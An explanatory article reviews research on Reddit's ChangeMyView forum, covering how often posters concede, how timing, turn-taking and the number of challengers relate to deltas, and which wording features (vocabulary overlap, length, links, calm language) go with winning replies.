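# What online records of conceded arguments show about why people change their minds

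## The forum and its record of concessions

ChangeMyView (CMV) is a forum on the social media site Reddit where people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster marks that reply with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician who was then 17, started the forum in January 2013 after noticing that his friends all thought alike. By March 2026 it had about 1.1 million visitors a week.

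Because the forum is public, anyone can collect years of its arguments and the record of which ones won concessions, and researchers have done so since 2016. They study how replies that win concessions differ from those that don't in timing, wording, the kind of argument made, and the people on either side. The findings are also relevant to AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which a judge decides between two arguing systems and may be swayed by the better style.

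### From post to delta

Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, list the forum's rules at the time. The original poster, who states the opinion, must hold it personally and be open to changing it. They must explain their reasons in at least 500 characters and be ready to start answering replies within three hours. Anyone who replies to argue is a challenger. A challenger's direct reply to the original post, called a root reply, must dispute some aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. This means nobody may open a line of discussion by agreeing with the poster. Challengers may not be rude or accuse the poster of refusing to budge. The earliest threads ran under fewer of these rules, as Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) point out in *Winning Arguments*.

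Moderators enforce the rules mainly by deleting comments. They removed 22,788 by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019). The author of a deleted comment can appeal, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested whether deletion improves the offender's later behaviour. Some users kept commenting in the hours before a moderator removed the offending comment, which let the researchers separate the effect of the removal from the effect of having written something objectionable. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short run, but they found no evidence that it made people less toxic or more persuasive.

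A poster who wants to concede to a comment replies with the delta symbol or "!delta", according to the instructions for participants in *Venire* (2024), a study of a moderation tool. The name comes from mathematics, where delta stands for change. Under the forum's rule, the reply should include "a delta symbol and an explanation of the change", as The Next Web (2019) reported. A program called DeltaBot then confirms the award and updates a public leaderboard. Each user's running total also appears beside their name, so deltas also serve as a score. Any reader whose view has changed may award one, but Tan and colleagues count only those from the original poster.

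Tan and colleagues use a thread about tontines to show the typical shape of a discussion. A tontine is a pool of money whose annual payout the surviving members share equally, so each member's share grows as the others die. The poster wanted tontines made legal, and the post drew 54 replies, about the average. One challenger's root reply began a polite exchange with the poster that ran eleven messages deep, and neither gave way. A later root reply led to a much shorter exchange. The poster answered it with a delta, DeltaBot confirmed the award, and a couple more messages followed. Of the 17 replies that Tan and colleagues reproduce, the poster credited only that root reply.

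*What Gets Echoed?* (Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan, 2019) reprints a thread that shows what a concession sounds like. The poster held that most hit artists are bad musicians because their songs are repetitive, their lyrics are generic, and many of them don't write their own material. The poster admitted that this was probably a snobbish view and asked to be talked out of it. The winning reply argued that appreciating music means recognising patterns, that the young need simple ones, and that people use music for different things, such as dancing, studying or filling the silence at a dinner party. In the explanation that came with the delta, the poster admitted never having considered that music serves different purposes. The poster also accepted that artists needn't write their own songs, while still liking it when they do, but did not go as far as calling hit artists good musicians.

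The rules allow partial concessions of this kind, and a poster can make several. Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, describe a post arguing that the law should not treat massive companies and local businesses alike. It drew more than a hundred responses in six hours, and three of them earned deltas. The three arguments were that a large business would be hard to define, that the law already treats the two differently, and that the change would probably hurt the people the poster hoped to help. A researcher who counts deltas gives each of these deltas the same weight as a complete reversal.

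### How often anyone concedes

The collection behind *Winning Arguments* covers every thread from January 2013 to August 2015 whose author still had a Reddit account when the researchers gathered the data. It contains 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million messages. Researchers still use it a decade later. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, uses it because text written before 2016 cannot have come from one. Later collections are bigger. Atkinson and colleagues gathered more than 36,000 deltas with their explanations from the forum's first six years, and Na and DeDeo worked with 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies.

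The forum's success rate depends on whether it is measured by thread or by reply. In the 2016 data, about 30% of active threads ended with the poster awarding a delta. Na and DeDeo report that only about 1% of replies earn one. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) recounted the 2016 data after cleaning it and found 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments, or 1.1%.

About 30% of threads end in a concession even though only about 1% of replies win a delta, because a thread counts as a success if any one of its dozens of replies succeeds. If 100 threads have 54 replies each, and 30 of the posters concede and give an average of 1.5 deltas, that makes 45 deltas for 5,400 replies, or 0.8%. Two choices about what to count widen the gap. The 30% leaves out quiet threads, since Tan and colleagues required at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster. The 1%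 counts every comment under a post, including the poster's own, which could hardly win a delta from their author. Root replies have better odds. The main portion of Atkinson and colleagues' data has about 681,600 of them and 26,300 explained deltas, so even if every one of those deltas had gone to a root reply, fewer than 4 in 100 would have won.

Most people who take part never win at all. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) covers 23,095 users from the part of the 2016 data that deals with social, ethical and political questions. Of these, 91.3% had received no delta and 6.4% had received exactly one. (The count includes people who only posted opinions and never challenged anybody.)

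Other published rates mostly reflect how researchers picked their samples. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives 10–15% as the typical success rate of a counterargument, which only a narrower selection of replies could produce. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) filtered a different collection down to 1,822 well-structured threads, of which 327 (18%) contained a delta, and then drew 250 with a delta and 250 without. Balancing the sample is useful because, on the raw replies, a program that always predicted failure would be right about 99% of the time without having learned anything about persuasion. However, accuracy on a balanced sample is a poor guide to how well anyone could spot a winning reply on the forum itself.

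### What other records of debate lack

The obvious alternative source is Debate.org, a now-closed site where two users argued a question in rounds and other users voted. Voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after the debate, and who had argued more convincingly. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) describes a collection of 78,376 debates and 195,724 votes from the site, or about two and a half votes per debate, so the verdicts rest on little evidence. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) started from 77,655 debates and dropped those that ended in a tie or were decided by a single vote, which left 2,606.

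Debate.org's low vote counts are a smaller problem than what the votes record. A voter is a bystander who may never have cared about the question, and each vote covers a whole debate, so nobody can tell which argument was persuasive. Polls taken before and after a staged debate have the same limitation, because they measure how much the audience's opinions changed but not what changed them. On CMV, the person who held the view names the reply that changed it. Tan and colleagues add that several challengers try to change the same person's mind about the same stated reasons, so a researcher can compare a reply that worked with one that failed on the same reader.

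Musi and colleagues studied replies that grant the other side a point before disagreeing, a move that writers on rhetoric have recommended since antiquity. On CMV, the move was about equally common in winning and losing replies. The researchers then ran their detection program on Yahoo News comments that paid annotators had labelled as persuasive or not, and the move was more common in those labelled persuasive. The two sets differ in other ways, and the annotators were marking persuasive language or an intent to persuade and could not know whether the comments had persuaded anyone. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be wary of assuming that what looks persuasive to an onlooker does persuade people.

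Debate.org has one advantage over CMV, which is that its voters gave their position before and after a debate even if it hadn't changed. A CMV poster who is half convinced and says nothing leaves no record. The delta is all or nothing, and *Change My View?* (2026) warns that it almost certainly understates smaller shifts. There are also doubts about whether every delta marks a real change of belief.

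A delta also doesn't show whether the new view is true. Moderators police conduct but not content, and the forum has no set of correct answers to check views against. Many of the questions, such as whether hit artists are bad musicians, have no settled answer. Even when there is one, a poster talked out of a correct belief awards the same delta as one talked out of a mistake. The forum's records are therefore evidence about what persuades people, and only indirectly, if at all, about what should persuade them.

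### Reasons, cues and associations

Psychologists have long distinguished two ways a message can change someone's mind. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration is how much thought a person gives to the reasons in a message. Someone who cares about the question and is able to think it through takes the "central route", where persuasion depends on how good the reasons are. Someone who is distracted or indifferent takes the "peripheral route" and relies on cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of points. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes much the same distinction, between weighing content and applying rules of thumb like "experts are usually right", but puts more emphasis on people doing both at once. For example, a reader can follow an argument closely and still find it more convincing because of who wrote it.

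CMV ought to favour the central route, because its posters have written out their reasons, asked for criticism and agreed to stay and answer it. But the page is also full of cues, such as the challenger's delta count, bullet points and links, and a cue can be hard to tell apart from a reason. Tan and colleagues print two root replies to a poster who thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One raised three numbered objections: who decides what is reckless, how drivers would judge when to overtake, and how insurers and courts would assign fault. The other, which earned the delta, was longer and mostly developed a single worry, that drivers need to know roughly how fast everyone else will be going. Longer replies can be more explicit and convey more information, as Tan and colleagues note, so the extra words may have contained the explanation the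 poster needed. But the length itself may have impressed the poster, and the delta doesn't show which happened.

Most findings from the forum are associations like this one, between a feature of the text and a concession. Researchers often report the strength of an association as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of success (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) change when the feature rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no association. *Accelerating Social Science Research* describes the odds ratio as how many times more likely success becomes, which is roughly right when success is rare but misleading when it is common. An odds ratio of 2 turns a 1% chance into about 2%, but a 30% chance into only 46%.

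An association can also come from a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the feature and the outcome, so that they occur together without one causing the other. Na and DeDeo give the thread's topic as an example. Arguments about definitions may be especially common in threads on abortion, and people may be less willing to change their minds about abortion than about less heated topics. A plain tally would then make definitional arguments look weak when the topic was the cause. Na and DeDeo could check for this by comparing arguments within the same topic, but this works only for factors that someone has thought of and can measure. Tan and colleagues claim no causal explanation for their findings.

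## Timing, turn-taking and the number of challengers

Apart from what people write, concessions are linked to when a challenger arrives, how long the poster keeps answering and how many other people are arguing. Tan and colleagues studied these patterns only in the active threads that gave the 30% concession rate. Later researchers have re-examined several of the findings with more data.

### Entering early

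To study entry order, Tan and colleagues narrowed the sample further, to posts that at least ten different people had challenged. The first two challengers were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Challengers were ranked by when they first commented, so someone who entered first and won two days later counts as an early winner. The opposite result was also plausible, because a latecomer can read the failed attempts and write something better.

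Tan and colleagues found that early entry still helped among people taking part in CMV for the first time, a check on whether skilled regulars were simply getting in first. Manzoor (2020), in *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, ran a much larger test. It covered 1,026,201 debates between March 2013 and October 2019, each consisting of one challenger's response to a post, and 3.5% of them succeeded. Manzoor compared challengers to the same post and adjusted for their past record and the words they used. Entering about 24 places later was associated with a success rate 0.9 percentage points lower, a drop of roughly a quarter from the average. The gap was 1.1 points when Manzoor compared each challenger's early entries with the same person's late ones, so the skill of early arrivals can't be the whole explanation.

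A drop of a quarter over 24 places is much smaller than a threefold drop over ten, but the two are compatible if most of the fall happens in the first few places. Manzoor fitted a straight line through threads of every length, and a straight line understates a steep early drop.

Even a threefold gap is little help in predicting which challenger will win. If the first of ten challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, with the chance falling steadily in between, a randomly chosen winner would have entered before a randomly chosen loser from the same thread only about 60% of the time. Tan and colleagues also paired similarly worded replies to the same post, one that won a delta and one that didn't. Choosing by entry order alone identified the winner in 54.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

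Manzoor attributes the advantage of arriving early to the poster's waning attention and the shrinking supply of unused arguments. The first reason is plausible, because the forum's three-hour rule covers when posters start replying, not how long they stay. Their attention is also scarce. In the threads of about 90 comments that Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020) studied in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, posters answered only about ten comments. Early replies also have longer to collect upvotes, which affect the order in which Reddit displays them. However, the records don't show which replies a poster read, so we can't distinguish a late reply that failed to persuade from one the poster never saw.

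The second reason is that early challengers raise the easy objections, leaving latecomers to repeat them. Manzoor's adjustment for wording can't rule this out, because a repeated objection may use the same words as the original and fail only because the poster has already heard it. The matched pairs are some evidence against it. If being first with an objection were most of the advantage, the earlier of two similar replies should win much more often than 54.3% of the time. The test is rough, though, because two replies can share vocabulary and still make different points.

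Late replies may also succeed less often because many arrive after the poster has conceded. Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát (2023), in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, analyzed 3,051 threads from the 2016 data. Where the poster changed their view, an average of 58 replies came before the delta and 34 after it. Someone who has already given up the weakest part of a view has less left to concede. This would lower the success rate of late replies even if the poster read every one with equal care.

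It also complicates a later result on order. Guo and colleagues tried to pick out the winning comments within whole discussions, using only threads that contained a delta. A comment's relative place in the discussion had by far the largest weight in their model, −0.674, and the next largest was 0.117, for links. Features of the setting, such as order and thread length, predicted deltas better than features of the language, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.73. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random winning comment above a random losing one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the setting features included whether the poster had written the comment, and posters don't award deltas to themselves, so part of that lead came from ruling out the posters' own comments.

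Latecomers may have one advantage, because earlier challengers have made the poster easier to persuade. Guo and colleagues give the example of a poster who thought random encounters, a feature of games like the *Final Fantasy* series, were bad design. One challenger mentioned that the feature had survived because people liked it, but the poster answered a different part of the reply. Other challengers then argued over whether being addictive makes a game good. When a later challenger observed that people who like gambling enjoy this sort of thing, the poster suddenly felt sentimental about random encounters and no longer quite wanted them gone. A similar point had failed earlier, and Guo and colleagues think the comments in between had a cumulative influence.

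Their statistical evidence for this is mixed. A model that processed comments in sequence scored 0.87, barely above the 0.86 of one that processed each comment separately. The sequential model reached 0.90 when they split threads into rounds at each of the poster's replies. But the score fell to 0.70 when they linked comments directly to the earlier comments they answered or resembled, which should have captured cases like the gambling remark. They suspect their hand-written rules for linking comments caused the drop.

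### Arguing back and forth

Tan and colleagues counted how many replies a challenger made in discussions between only that challenger and the poster. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to earn a delta than those who replied once, but the chance fell sharply in longer exchanges. About one in 3,000 attempts with five replies succeeded, and none of the 129 attempts with six or more did.

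The rise could occur even if the extra replies persuade no one. Posters ignore most comments, and a poster who answers a challenger has at least read the argument and found it worth a response. Tan and colleagues suggest that some engagement may signal the poster's interest. The extra replies may also help by clearing up a misunderstanding or answering an objection, and the forum's records can't separate the two explanations.

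Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation for the fall: too much engagement can indicate "futile insistence". But few long exchanges would end in a concession even if insistence did no harm. Suppose that every poster who will yield to a given challenger does so within three replies, and that the others keep arguing for as long as the challenger does. Then no exchange of six replies will end in a delta, though the sixth reply did not cause the failure. The length of an exchange is partly a result of the poster's resistance, so the figures don't show that challengers should stop after four replies.

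Another possibility is that the two people have wandered off the subject. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018), which describes a program that predicts changes of view from the weak points in a poster's reasoning, lists as a limitation that the topic may drift from the original post as an exchange proceeds. A challenger could then win the side argument without affecting the view that the poster came to discuss.

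The counts themselves may also be unreliable. At the 3.5% success rate in Manzoor's data, 129 attempts would produce only four or five wins, so the absence of wins at six or more replies is weaker evidence than it sounds. The figure for five replies is much stronger evidence, but it is odd that about 3,000 exchanges got that far and only 129 went further. Reddit hides replies nested about ten levels deep behind a link, and a challenger who alternates with the poster makes a fifth reply at the ninth level. If data collection often stopped near that depth, it would have cut some long exchanges short and missed late deltas or DeltaBot's confirmations of them. This is a guess, and at least some deeper discussions did make it into the data, such as the eleven-message exchange about tontines.

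A later study, *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* (Papakonstantinou and Horne, 2023), supports the rising part of the curve. It compared people at the top of the forum's all-time leaderboard with equally active users who persuaded less often, and found that the top persuaders engaged in more back-and-forth. This is consistent with the collapse at five replies, because someone can argue more than average by regularly staying for a second or third reply. It also makes it less likely that persistence itself puts posters off.

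### More challengers

A poster is more likely to concede when more people challenge their view, though each extra challenger adds less than the one before. Tan and colleagues consider two possible reasons. Seeing many people disagree might be persuasive in itself, an effect psychologists call social proof. Or a larger group might offer a wider variety of arguments, one of which suits the poster.

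Probability alone would produce the diminishing returns. If every challenger independently had a 3.5% chance of winning, a post with ten challengers would have a 30% chance of at least one concession, a post with twenty would have 51%, and a post with forty would have 76%. The first ten challengers add 30 percentage points and the next ten add only 21, because some of the posters persuaded by the second ten would have conceded to the first ten anyway. On the forum, returns should diminish faster, since later challengers do worse and some posters won't yield to anyone.

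To separate the effect of more challengers from that of more varied arguments, Tan and colleagues looked inside subtrees. A subtree is a root reply and everything below it, and people within one mostly discuss the same argument, so variety is roughly constant. They compared subtrees with one challenger to those with several. Because the odds of success vary with length, they matched subtrees on the total number of replies, using only those with two to four. Subtrees with a single challenger did better at every length, which suggests that numbers are not persuasive in themselves.

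This is evidence against social proof, but other differences could explain the result. Tan and colleagues note that the extra challengers may add nothing or even disagree with one another, and that root replies which attract several challengers may have been weaker to begin with. The poster's involvement probably differs too. When a subtree has several replies but only one challenger, the poster normally wrote the rest and is therefore engaged. With several challengers, the replies may be an argument among bystanders that the poster never joined. The result could again reflect the benefit of the poster's attention.

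The test also does not show that variety changes minds across a whole thread. A post may attract many challengers because its reasoning has an obvious flaw, or because the poster keeps the discussion going by answering people, and either would also make a concession more likely. Variety is still the more natural explanation, since posts with several deltas often have them for different arguments, as the one about massive companies and local businesses did.

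### Who replies to whom

Dambanemuya and colleagues treated each discussion as a network, with participants as points and each reply as an arrow from its writer to the person answered. Their 3,051 threads involved 34,907 challengers. They paired each winner with a loser from the same thread who had used similar words, and measured both people's positions in the network just before the delta was awarded.

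Winners had written slightly more replies than losers (2.14 against 2.02 on average) and received slightly fewer (1.37 against 1.52). The ratio of replies written to replies received was the most informative network measure (1.66 on average for winners and 1.51 for losers). Adding it to a model that already used language features raised its AUC by about 8%, to 0.706. Dambanemuya and colleagues suggest that successful challengers first explore other people's views and then combine them into a stronger argument. They also interpret network position as a peripheral cue.

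These numbers fall well short of supporting either reading. The average challenger had written only about two comments, which leaves little room for exploring, and the count doesn't separate replies to the poster from replies to other challengers. Some of the difference could also come from when the replies were counted. Right before a delta, the winner has often just posted the winning comment, and nobody has had time to answer it. The loser may have posted hours earlier and collected replies since. This would give winners a higher ratio of replies written to replies received, whatever their strategy.

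Dambanemuya and colleagues then followed the same pairs to the end of the discussion. After the delta, winners gained about 2.2 more incoming replies than losers. The gain was almost as large excluding replies to the winning comment itself, so other people seem to turn to whatever else the winner has written. Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media*, likewise found that winning comments draw about two and a half times as many replies as losing ones. But every winning comment gets at least one reply, the one that awards the delta, and many losing comments get none. Attention that follows a concession can't have caused it, so counting replies in a finished thread will exaggerate how popular winners were beforehand.

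Dambanemuya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether position affects persuasion without an experiment. In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, they wrote that position influences persuasiveness, but they changed this to "associated with" in the published version of *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*.

### Practice

Frequent challengers win a larger share of their attempts than people who challenge rarely. To see whether they had improved with practice, Tan and colleagues divided each person's attempts into four equal periods, looking only at people who had tried to change at least 16 views. The success rate didn't rise from one period to the next. Frequent challengers seem to have been better from the start, perhaps because people who win early are more likely to keep challenging. The delta count beside a regular's name may also help. *Status Biases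 in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor et al., 2022) tested this by hiding the count.

Tan and colleagues offer another explanation, that experienced challengers come to prefer harder posts, which would hide any improvement in skill. Manzoor used a larger dataset to compare people with their earlier selves, adjusting for the month and for how early they entered each thread, and found no detectable effect of experience. By that estimate, a thousand more challenges would change the success rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. But the comparison didn't hold the difficulty of the posts constant, so it doesn't show whether harder posts hid an improvement.

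Wiegmann and colleagues partly disagree. They studied 3,801 people who had each written at least ten root replies, divided equally into three groups. "Good" debaters won deltas for at least 5% of those replies, "average" debaters won some deltas but for fewer than 5%, and "poor" debaters won none. The success rate of good debaters stayed about the same over their time on the forum, while that of average debaters almost doubled.

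They also report that the gaps between a person's deltas shrink up to about the fifth, but their measure makes such a result almost inevitable. They expressed each gap as a share of all the person's comments. Someone with twenty deltas can't have gaps averaging more than about a twentieth of the total, whereas someone with two can have a much larger one, and only people with many deltas appear in the later part of the graph. They found no correlation between how many comments people had made and how often they succeeded, but this means little because they had deliberately matched good, average and poor debaters on the number of comments.

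The near doubling among average debaters is harder to dismiss. Their arguments may have improved, but they may also have learned to reply sooner, or posters in general may have become readier to concede. Manzoor's adjustments for entry order and month would remove the last two effects, which may be why the larger study found no improvement.

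## How winning replies are worded

Challengers choose their words, but they have little control over when a poster stops reading or how many other people join in. Tan and colleagues compared winning and losing replies to the same post, because differences in wording between all winning and all losing replies might only reflect which topics produce more deltas.

### Matched pairs

Each matched pair consists of a challenger who won a delta and one from the same thread who didn't. The second challenger was the one whose root reply had the most similar vocabulary to the winner's, leaving aside very common words like "the" and "of". For example, the two replies about driving at any speed answer the same person, and because they use many of the same words, they probably make similar claims. The difference between them should therefore have more to do with how the challengers put their case.

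Tan and colleagues dropped root replies of fewer than 50 words, which are often clarifying questions rather than arguments. They also kept only threads with at least ten challengers and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last message. Posters in these threads are more likely to have read several arguments and rejected some, though they may not have read any particular one. The researchers ran the comparison on root replies alone and then on everything the challenger wrote in that line of discussion.

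This left 3,456 pairs from threads posted up to early May 2015, which the researchers used to look for patterns and train their models. They kept another 807 pairs, from the following four months, for testing. They ran the final test only once, so they couldn't keep adjusting the models until the result looked good. The score is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a model picks the winning reply. Guessing would score 50%.

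Ideally both replies in a pair would also be the same length, but there wasn't enough data to match on vocabulary and length together. Tan and colleagues matched on vocabulary because annotators in a pilot found pairs with similar vocabulary easier to compare than pairs of similar length. To control for length, they ran what they call the truncated test, cutting the longer root reply to the same number of words as the shorter one and repeating the analysis. A feature that still separates winners from losers after the cut must reflect something besides length. A feature that no longer separates them may still have mattered, because the cut may have removed the part of the reply that persuaded the poster.

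### Overlap with the post

The most useful features turned out to be the ones that compare a reply's vocabulary with the post's. Suppose that the post has *p* distinct words, the reply has *r*, and they share *s*. There are four measures of overlap:

- common words: *s*
- reply fraction, the share of the reply's words that are also in the post: *s* / *r*
- post fraction, the share of the post's words that are also in the reply: *s* / *p*
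- Jaccard similarity, the shared words as a fraction of all the distinct words in either text: *s* / (*r* + *p* − *s*)

Tan and colleagues calculated each one for content words, which carry the subject matter, for function words like "the", "but" and "of", and for all words together.

For example, two replies might each share 8 of a post's 20 distinct content words. Reply A has 40 distinct content words and reply B has 20.

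| Measure | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 8 | 8 |
| Reply fraction | 8/40 = 0.20 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Post fraction | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity | 8/52 ≈ 0.15 | 8/32 = 0.25 |

Two of the measures don't distinguish between the two replies. The other two are lower for reply A because it contains 32 content words that the poster hadn't used, while reply B contains 12.

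Winning replies tended to look like reply A. They had a lower reply fraction and a lower Jaccard similarity in content words, including in the truncated test. Winning and losing replies both began close to the post's vocabulary and then moved away from it, but winning replies were less similar to the post overall.

By contrast, winners matched the post more closely on function words, but only when replies were compared at full length. In the truncated test, where both replies were the same length, winners overlapped less with the post on every measure, including those for function words. This weakens the case for advising people to bring new material but present it in the poster's own manner.

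Length can explain the original result. English has only a few hundred function words, so a longer reply will use more of the ones in the post. Suppose the post has 50 of them. A short reply with 30, including 24 from the post, has a Jaccard similarity of 24/56, or 0.43. A longer reply with 45, including 34 from the post, has a similarity of 34/61, or 0.56, even though its writer did not imitate the poster. The finding about content words is therefore more reliable.

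Even that finding might partly reflect how the pairs were made. Each loser was chosen because its wording resembled the winner's. Words shared by two replies to the same post often come from the post, so this method favours losers that stick close to the post, whether or not that is why they lost. But the method can't fully explain the finding, because Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, paired winners with random losers from the same thread and also found that length, links and new words were associated with winning.

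### Length, and the counts that restate it

Choosing the longer root reply in each pair identifies the winning one about 60% of the time. This rises to 66% when the comparison includes everything the challenger wrote in the exchange, but part of that increase may be due to the poster, because a challenger who gets answers has a reason to write more.

Longer replies still win more often in much newer threads. For *PerSo* (2026), Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues collected 200 pairs of replies posted between January 2024 and October 2025. The winners averaged 242 words and the losers 155, and the longer reply won in 65.5% of pairs. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 60% from 2016, because Zamani and colleagues didn't match the replies on vocabulary, and they kept a pair only if the poster had answered both replies and the winner had more upvotes. If other readers also prefer long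 replies, the upvote rule would exaggerate the advantage of length.

Winning replies are longer than losing ones, so they contain more of almost everything. Tan and colleagues found that winning root replies had more hedges (phrases like "it could be the case"), examples, personal pronouns, question marks, and positive and negative words. Suppose everyone on the forum hedges once every 50 words. A winning reply of 242 words would then contain about five hedges, and a losing reply of 155 words about three. The number of hedges would help predict the winner even though winning and losing replies hedged at the same rate.

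Most of these differences disappear when each count is divided by the length of the reply. Hedges, examples and pronouns no longer reliably separated winners from losers, and two differences reversed. Winning root replies had fewer positive words per word written, and winners asked fewer questions for their length across the whole exchange. Winners also used "you" more often in total, but *Attentive Interaction Model*, which adjusted word weights for comment length, found that phrases like "you are" and "then you" were associated with failure, while "I" and "me" were associated with success.

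It's still unclear whether hedging helps. In theory, it could make an argument sound weak, or soften the tone and make the argument easier to accept. The raw count of hedges favours their use, but the rate gives no evidence either way. Chen and colleagues found that definitive words help, which is some evidence against softening. But in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had a language model score replies for how far they narrowed their claims, marked exceptions or stressed that the answer depends on context. The winning reply scored higher in 59.6% of pairs. These results may be compatible, since a challenger can limit a claim to certain cases and then state it with complete confidence.

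### Links, calm words and formatting

The evidence for links is stronger than for most features. Winning replies contained more links, both in total and per word, and the difference remained in the truncated test. Tan and colleagues contrast this with the "backfire effect", the idea that people shown evidence against a deeply held belief come to hold it more strongly. CMV is a weak test of that idea, because its posters have asked for evidence against their views.

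The result doesn't show that posters read the linked sources. The strongest results were for links to .com addresses, whereas links to universities and PDF documents might be expected to do best if posters were judging the quality of the sources. Tan and colleagues suspect the .com result was strongest because .com links are so common, which makes any difference easier to detect.

Winning replies also used calmer language. Tan and colleagues measured this by averaging published ratings of words' emotional intensity over each reply's content words. In these ratings, "librarian" and "dull" are calm and "terrorism" is intense. Winning replies were calmer in all three versions of the comparison, especially in the opening part of the reply. Their wording was also slightly less cheerful, but no more or less concrete.

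These ratings apply to words rather than tone, so a calm reply about terrorism can score as more intense than an angry one about librarians. Comparing replies to the same post reduces this problem, because both challengers are usually discussing the same thing. A more direct measure of tone gives a weaker result. When Arnaudo and colleagues had replies scored for combative or mocking language, the winning reply was the more confrontational one in 48.5% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. Moderators remove rude comments, so the forum's records may contain too few hostile replies to show how hostility affects persuasion.

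The evidence on formatting is poor. Winning replies had more bullet points, bold text and italics, but only the difference in italics remained after adjusting for length. The truncated test doesn't resolve this, because cutting a reply at a fixed number of words destroys its layout. Winning replies may have more formatting simply because long replies need more organising than short ones.

### What 65% accuracy means

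In the final test, the overlap features alone identified the winning root reply in 65.1% of pairs. A model that used every common word in the replies was right in 59.6%, about the same as length alone. Adding the style features to the overlap features improved accuracy only slightly. In the truncated test, which was designed to remove length as a clue, the style features lost much of their accuracy, but the overlap features were still right in about 64% of pairs.

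Arnaudo and colleagues repeated the test on 800 of the 807 pairs, leaving out those with very short or very long replies. The 2016 features scored 63.75%, with a margin of error of a little over three points, and length alone scored 59.25%. The original result therefore holds up, at about the same modest size. A model with 65% accuracy is right about 13 of every 20 pairs, compared with about 10 for guessing.

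Finding the winner among all the replies in a thread is much harder. Nabhani and colleagues count an average of 50 comments and 0.57 deltas per post. In a thread with 50 replies and one winner, a model that ranks the winner above any given loser 65% of the time would still rank about 17 losers above it on average, putting the winner around 18th.

The low success rate also means that a reply predicted to win will still probably lose. Out of 1,000 replies, about 10 win. A test that picked out 65% of the winners and wrongly picked out 35% of the losers would list about 353 replies, of which 6 or 7 had won. A reply on the list would have a 1.8% chance of being a winner, compared with 1% for all replies. The calculation is rough, partly because the 65% comes from pairs of similar, fairly long replies, and one-line comments would be easier to rule out.

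A thread reproduced in *Attentive Interaction Model* shows the difference between ranking replies and predicting success. The poster thought that the SAT, an American college entrance exam, shouldn't include trigonometry. One challenger argued that the exam hadn't kept the poster out of college, only out of colleges that wanted stronger mathematics. Another said that nobody who lacks trigonometry knows much geometry. The model gave the first reply a 7.3% chance of a delta and the second 3.9%. The first won the delta, so the model ranked the replies correctly, but it predicted that both would probably fail.

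### Style or information

Links and new vocabulary, like the length of the winning reply about speed limits, may reflect either style or substance. A challenger could add all three without improving the argument, but one with more relevant facts will also need more words, different words and more sources. The more often the second explanation is right, the less the forum's records show that style persuades people.

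The truncated test can't show whether length itself persuades, because cutting a reply also removes information. Experiments that vary length can have the same problem. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied how much text a language model could write when trying to persuade another model. Longer messages persuaded more, with diminishing returns. But a model with more room can also add reasons, and the readers weren't people. A better experiment would show people the same argument with and without padding.

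The overlap results are some evidence that winners didn't pad their replies. Restating the poster's view would raise the fraction of a reply's words that also appear in the post, and winning replies had a lower fraction. However, irrelevant stories would also lower it, as would synonyms such as "automobile" for "car", so a low fraction doesn't show that a reply contained facts new to the poster.

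Reading the threads helps a little. *Attentive Interaction Model* began by comparing a sample of comments that had won deltas with others that hadn't. Correcting the poster on details was common and often failed, even when the correction was valid. Successful comments usually pointed out a gap in the poster's reasoning and offered another way of looking at the issue.

One example is a poster who called DNA tests, especially for dogs, "bullshit". The poster had never seen one identify a purebred dog, and a test had said that the poster's mother was a quarter black when none of her parents or grandparents were. The winning reply explained how the genetic markers behind such tests can change between generations, and concluded that the tests have limits but aren't worthless. A losing reply explained that the mother's result was possible even though none of her grandparents were black. Both replies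 gave the poster new information about genetics, but the winning one applied to DNA tests in general and the losing one mainly to one piece of the poster's evidence. This difference is in what the challengers chose to argue about and has little to do with style.

Arnaudo and colleagues tried to measure such differences on a large scale. They had a language model make 6,000 comparisons among 300 exchanges and describe the differences each time. They grouped the descriptions into 29 traits and had a model score the replies in the test pairs on each trait. The winning reply scored higher for concrete illustration in 60.4% of pairs and for external evidence in 57.5%, but for vivid phrasing in only 54.6%. If these figures are taken at face value, substance counts for more than presentation.

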